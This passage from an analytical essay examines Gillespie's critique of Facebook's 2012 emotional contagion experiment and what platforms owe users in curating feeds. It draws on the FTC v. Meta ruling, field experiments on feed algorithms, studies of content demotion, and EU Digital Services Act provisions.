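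Zhao argues that a system is not acting as an editor if it predicts what will engage a user without considering what the videos contain. The note also quotes Justice Samuel Alito's view that arranging posts chronologically is not expressive. A feed that ranks purely by predicted engagement would be a good example of Gillespie's hybrid, because it would be too selective for a conduit but not expressive enough for an editor. Such feeds may be very rare. Zhao cites the legal scholars Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, who think the number of algorithms covered by the exception is "probably close to nil" and cite *Custodians of the Internet* for the point that all platforms moderate.

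### A feed with fewer friends

Friends' posts are now a small part of what people see on Facebook. In November 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the government's claim in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) that Facebook's parent company, Meta, held a monopoly in "personal social networking". The court found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook viewing friends' content, and 7% of their time on Instagram, which Meta also owns. Fewer than 15% of the posts people see in the News Feed are original posts from friends. Their replacements are mostly short videos by strangers, recommended by an AI system.

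These figures come largely from Meta's own exhibits, and the company had an interest in showing that it was no longer mainly a network of friends. In one of its documents, friends' share of the feed is 25%, possibly because that figure includes posts that friends reshared. Even that is well below the share in the early 2010s, when, according to the court, both apps mainly showed friends' content.

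Gillespie's third premise describes the News Feed of 2014 much better than today's. A stranger who makes a video for whoever will watch it is more like a sitcom writer than a letter writer, and has little reason to feel betrayed when a particular user doesn't see it. People now do most of their sharing in private messages, which are much closer to mail. The functions that Facebook had combined have partly separated again within the same company. *The feed is the content* (Sloan, 2026) quotes the writer Nicholas Carr, who goes further and calls the feed a media production for "an audience of one", with the social media company as its publisher.

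According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, the court regarded the shift towards strangers' videos as a response to what consumers preferred. That would be a good defence for a television network, but it doesn't help people who still use the feed to tell their friends something, because their posts now compete with a vast supply of videos as well as other friends' news. Someone whose friend's father has died may be less likely to learn of it from the feed today than in 2012.

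## The power to select, and what a platform owes its users

Facebook could reply that it never promised anyone news of a bereavement and may design its product as it likes, and Gillespie agrees up to a point. In his Culture Digitally post, he argues that a medium's preferred design is acceptable until it conflicts with a competing interest. American telephone companies could run their networks as they chose, but the country required them to serve everyone, even where it was unprofitable. Television producers may play on viewers' emotions in a sitcom, but people worry when cable news pundits do the same with fear, because journalism has an obligation to the public interest.

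He then asks what the competing interest is for a feed. His two precedents give less guidance than they seem to, because universal telephone service was a legal duty, while a pundit's duty not to frighten people is mostly a professional norm that many pundits ignore. Even if we found the right interest for a feed, we would still have to decide whether the law should enforce it.

### Science or power

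Gillespie calls it "troublingly narrow" to see science as the competing interest, as some people did in 2014. They thought the experiment was wrong because researchers, unlike companies testing a product, owe their subjects consent and ethical review. The public heard about the manipulation because a scientific journal published it, but that doesn't make science the problem. If Facebook had run the same test to stop people leaving the site and kept the results to itself, it would still have withheld the same friends' posts, and no university board would have had a say.

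danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher who writes her name in lower case, was blunter. "It's not about research. It's a question of power," she wrote, in a post that the Social Media Collective quoted in its round-up of the debate. Her complaint was that Facebook makes decisions that have nothing to do with how its users want it to operate. In a later essay, *Untangling research and practice*, she argued that researchers who concentrated on review boards and consent had missed what upset people, and she called for an approach to ethics that treats corporate practice and research alike.

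boyd and Gillespie agree about research, but her objection would survive a reform that might satisfy him. If Facebook adopted a scrupulously fair way of choosing posts tomorrow, it would meet the kind of obligation he is looking for. It would also have made the decision alone.

### The news in the experiment's week

Gillespie proposes public debate as the competing interest, and illustrates this with events that took place during the experiment, which ran from 11 to 18 January 2012. There was violence and protest in Syria. The cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground in the Mediterranean. The Republican Party was choosing its presidential candidate, and Jon Huntsman dropped out of the race. On the last day of the experiment, websites went dark in protest against the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a copyright bill before the US Congress. Gillespie thinks Facebook and Twitter were, in many ways,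 the main places where people argued about the bill.

He doesn't claim that the researchers withheld posts on these subjects. They very probably did, though not on purpose, since it is hard to write about deaths in Syria without using the negative words that the software looked for. Kramer and colleagues' paper doesn't break down the withheld posts by subject, so readers can't tell how many were about the news.

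### Four standards and ten posts

Gillespie asks whether Facebook has an obligation to be "fair-minded, or impartial, or representative, or exhaustive" when it selects posts about public concerns. He doesn't define the four words, which on any natural reading describe different obligations.

Suppose ten posts from friends are waiting for a user on 18 January. Six oppose SOPA, two support it and two are about Syria. The six opposing SOPA are the most recent, and the user will read only five posts.

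| Standard | One way to apply it | Against SOPA | For SOPA | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Include all ten, read or not | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Representative | Keep the proportions | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Impartial | Ignore opinions and take the newest five | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair-minded | Give both sides an equal hearing | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The impartial feed applies the same rule to every post, but its result is the most one-sided, with five friends against the bill and nobody for it. The representative feed reflects this user's friends, who may be nothing like the country. The fair-minded feed gives two supporters as much room as six opponents, which some of the six might call unfair. It also requires Facebook to decide which questions have two sides and what the sides are, which gives the company more editorial power than it had before. An exhaustive feed takes the choice away from Facebook,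 but if a reader stops after five posts, the order still largely determines what they see.

Gillespie leaves the question open. He writes that the answers are "not clear" and that the strength of the public reaction should inform them.

All four standards concern public affairs, so none applies to the cousin who is moving house. Gillespie also says that a company has "a different obligation when you're delivering the communication of others", which is much closer to his original complaint, but he doesn't develop the idea. A modest version might be that a company need not deliver every message, as long as the sender or the recipient can find out when it hasn't.

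### Several orderings and some levers

Gillespie discussed more practical measures that July in an interview with Nieman Lab, a site about the future of journalism. He liked that Reddit, a discussion site, let people sort posts under headings such as "hot" and "controversial" and read what each one meant. Having several orderings reminds people that every ordering is somebody's choice. He also wanted users to be able to "pull the levers" by changing an algorithm's settings and watching the ranking change.

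His best example was Twitter's list of trending topics, which favoured subjects that came up among unconnected groups of people. Twitter could instead have shown what one close-knit group was discussing intensely while nobody else noticed. Gillespie thought that showing both lists, with a short explanation of the difference, would help users choose and would push the company to think about why the difference matters. He did not want people to use the levers to get all domestic news and no foreign news, which he called the worst problem of personalisation. He was also unsure that Reddit's headings were the right ones, or that the public expected Facebook to be a public service.

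These remedies would do a lot to make quiet curation visible. They would do less to limit the company's power, because it would still choose the options and set the default. In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, offered a chronological feed one tab away from its default algorithmic feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users that summer for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, and 76% of them were using the algorithmic feed, though many may have preferred it.

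### Consent and the dislike of experiments

Someone could accept all this and still object that Gillespie overlooks the plainest wrong in the case, which is that nobody asked the 689,003 people involved for their consent. In an Atlantic article that the Social Media Collective also quoted, Kate Crawford called it "a failure of imagination and methodology" to claim that good data science requires experiments on millions of people without their consent.

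Gillespie's argument does not excuse the researchers, but readers' consent would not have resolved his own complaint. Even if every participant had signed a form, Facebook would still have held back posts by their friends without the friends' consent.

Another objection is that people dislike experiments as such, so their anger is weak evidence about the feed. The evidence for this comes from 16 studies with 5,873 people, which Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. They cited the outcry over Facebook as one of several that seemed to follow the same pattern. (Michelle Meyer, the lead author, is not the Meyer who covered the affair for The Atlantic.)

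In one study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a list of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director would print the list on doctors' badges, others that the director would put it on posters, and others that the director would randomly assign patients to one or the other to find out which worked better. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, participants rated the badge 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Across the four studies in which the researchers coded people's comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that the patients hadn't consented or been told. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, though nobody had asked those patients either.

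Other psychologists dispute the result. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition, and that the effect disappeared in the seven scenarios they tested once they corrected a statistical problem. Meyer's group replied with further studies in Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, which argues that people can object to an experiment even when they approve of what it tests.

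Whoever is right, the Facebook experiment is a poor match for the cases Meyer and colleagues studied. They deliberately chose pairs of policies that people found acceptable, and hardly anyone would accept a News Feed that discarded cheerful posts at random for everybody. People had reason to object to what Facebook did to the feed as well as to its being an experiment. A general aversion to experiments may explain some of the shock at "living in a lab" among the commenters Hallinan and colleagues studied, but it can't explain the anger in Illinois, where people were looking at the ordinary feed.

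Meyer and colleagues think that people who would accept either policy untested should also accept a test comparing the two. People who object to the test might instead resolve the inconsistency by questioning why they accept untested changes so easily. For Facebook, that would mean scrutinizing the everyday feed more closely, as Gillespie and boyd wanted.

### Can a feed move people?

The small size of the 2012 effect is a more serious problem. Gillespie's complaint about undelivered messages still stands, but the small effect weakens boyd's argument about power, because it matters less who controls a feed if the feed can't change anyone. Three later field experiments, all with consenting participants, tested whether a feed can change people.

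During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a feed in reverse chronological order for three months. Their paper, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) notes that on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the amount of uncivil content fell by almost half. Making the feed more like Gillespie's conduit therefore had both good and bad effects on what users saw. It did not significantly change political knowledge, polarization or the other main attitudes.

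That result is good evidence that a few months without the algorithm don't change political opinions much, but weaker evidence that the algorithm never changed them. The participants had been using ranked feeds for years, and their friends still were, which affected what got shared. Iyer also quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who considered the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda".

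Gauthier and colleagues ran their study on X without the company's help, and tested turning the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, much as on Facebook. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, these users were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Party loyalty, hostility to the other party and wellbeing did not change.

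The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and those who later left the algorithmic feed kept following them. This is somewhat uncertain because the two comparisons involve different people. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it. The effect is also specific to X in 2023, where the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Still, 0.12 is about six times the largest standardised effect in the contagion study, although it is for opinions and the contagion study's figure is for words.

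The same study is relevant to Gillespie's question about public affairs. News organisations supplied 26.7% of the posts near the top of the chronological feed, but 11.3% of those in the algorithmic one.

The best evidence on feelings comes from *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, including Jeffrey Hancock, who also co-wrote the contagion paper. This time the 1,256 participants gave informed consent and installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds during the presidential campaign in the summer of 2024. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. After three days with no changes, the extension moved such posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, for one week.

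The researchers used short surveys inside the feed to ask people how they felt, so they didn't have to infer moods from vocabulary. The study's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad than their control group on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more were angrier and sadder by similar amounts. Calm and excitement didn't change. By the day after the experiment, neither group's emotions differed significantly from those of its control group.

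The effect on attitudes to the other party lasted a little longer. In the survey after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated that party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and those who had seen more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are only just distinguishable from zero. So a feed can change how people feel while they are reading it by much more than the 2012 results suggested, but these were angry political posts and mostly not friends' good or bad news.

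The researchers were wary of censorship, so they moved hostile posts down participants' X feeds instead of deleting them. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University. The change still cut the number of hostile posts people saw by 91%, and nearly three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

### Reduction without a trace

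Platforms had been using the same technique for years. In *Do Not Recommend?*, Gillespie (2022) calls it reduction. The company leaves a post up but makes people less likely to see it. Facebook announced such a policy in 2018 and YouTube in 2019, for material that nearly breaks the rules or could mislead people in harmful ways.

Human raters first judge a sample of posts or videos, and the company trains software to imitate their judgments. The ranking system then uses the software's output as a negative signal. A platform can remove a video from the pool of candidates, so that the video is never recommended however far the user scrolls, or keep it in the pool with a lower score. It can also do either for only some users. YouTube said its policy had led Americans to spend 70% less time, on average, watching such material when it was recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Outsiders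 can hardly check that figure.

Gillespie says reduction may be the most mature step platforms have taken in moderating content. He also reports less noble motives that people in the industry gave him, such as avoiding the accusations of censorship that follow a removal. He worries about how hard reduction is to detect. A deleted post is visibly missing, but a post shown to fewer people looks like one that nobody found interesting. Even the company would struggle to say how many readers a reduced post had lost, because no post has a normal reach to compare with.

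In 2014 Gillespie asked whether it was naive to want Facebook to be a trusted conduit, and answered "Maybe so". By 2022 his premise was that platforms cannot avoid curating and that asking them not to is nonsensical. He had also moved on from his four standards. He now argued that fairness, applied as a universal principle, tends to hide inequality, and that it is better to ask who gains visibility from a platform's choices and who loses it. The ten posts suggest that this is more useful than asking whether a feed is impartial, but answering it requires data that the companies mostly keep to themselves.

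### What European law requires

The European Union has since passed legal requirements similar to the explanations and alternative orderings that Gillespie proposed to Nieman Lab. Under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options users have for changing them. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like.

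The Act does not require feeds to be impartial or representative. The provision closest to Gillespie's public-interest concern is Article 34, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems pose to civic discourse and elections.

A platform can offer an option but make it hard to use. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram hid the non-profiled feed and switched people back to the profiled one when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and to preserve users' selection. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Such access matters because testing a platform's features generally requires the platform's cooperation, which is rare, as CSMaP's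 *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) points out.

Under Article 17 of the Act, a platform that demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must also tell the sender and give reasons. This directly addresses the problem of reduction without a trace. The rule doesn't cover ordinary ranking. Facebook doesn't have to tell anyone if it ranks a post about a father's death below a stranger's video because its software predicts that the video will hold people's attention longer.
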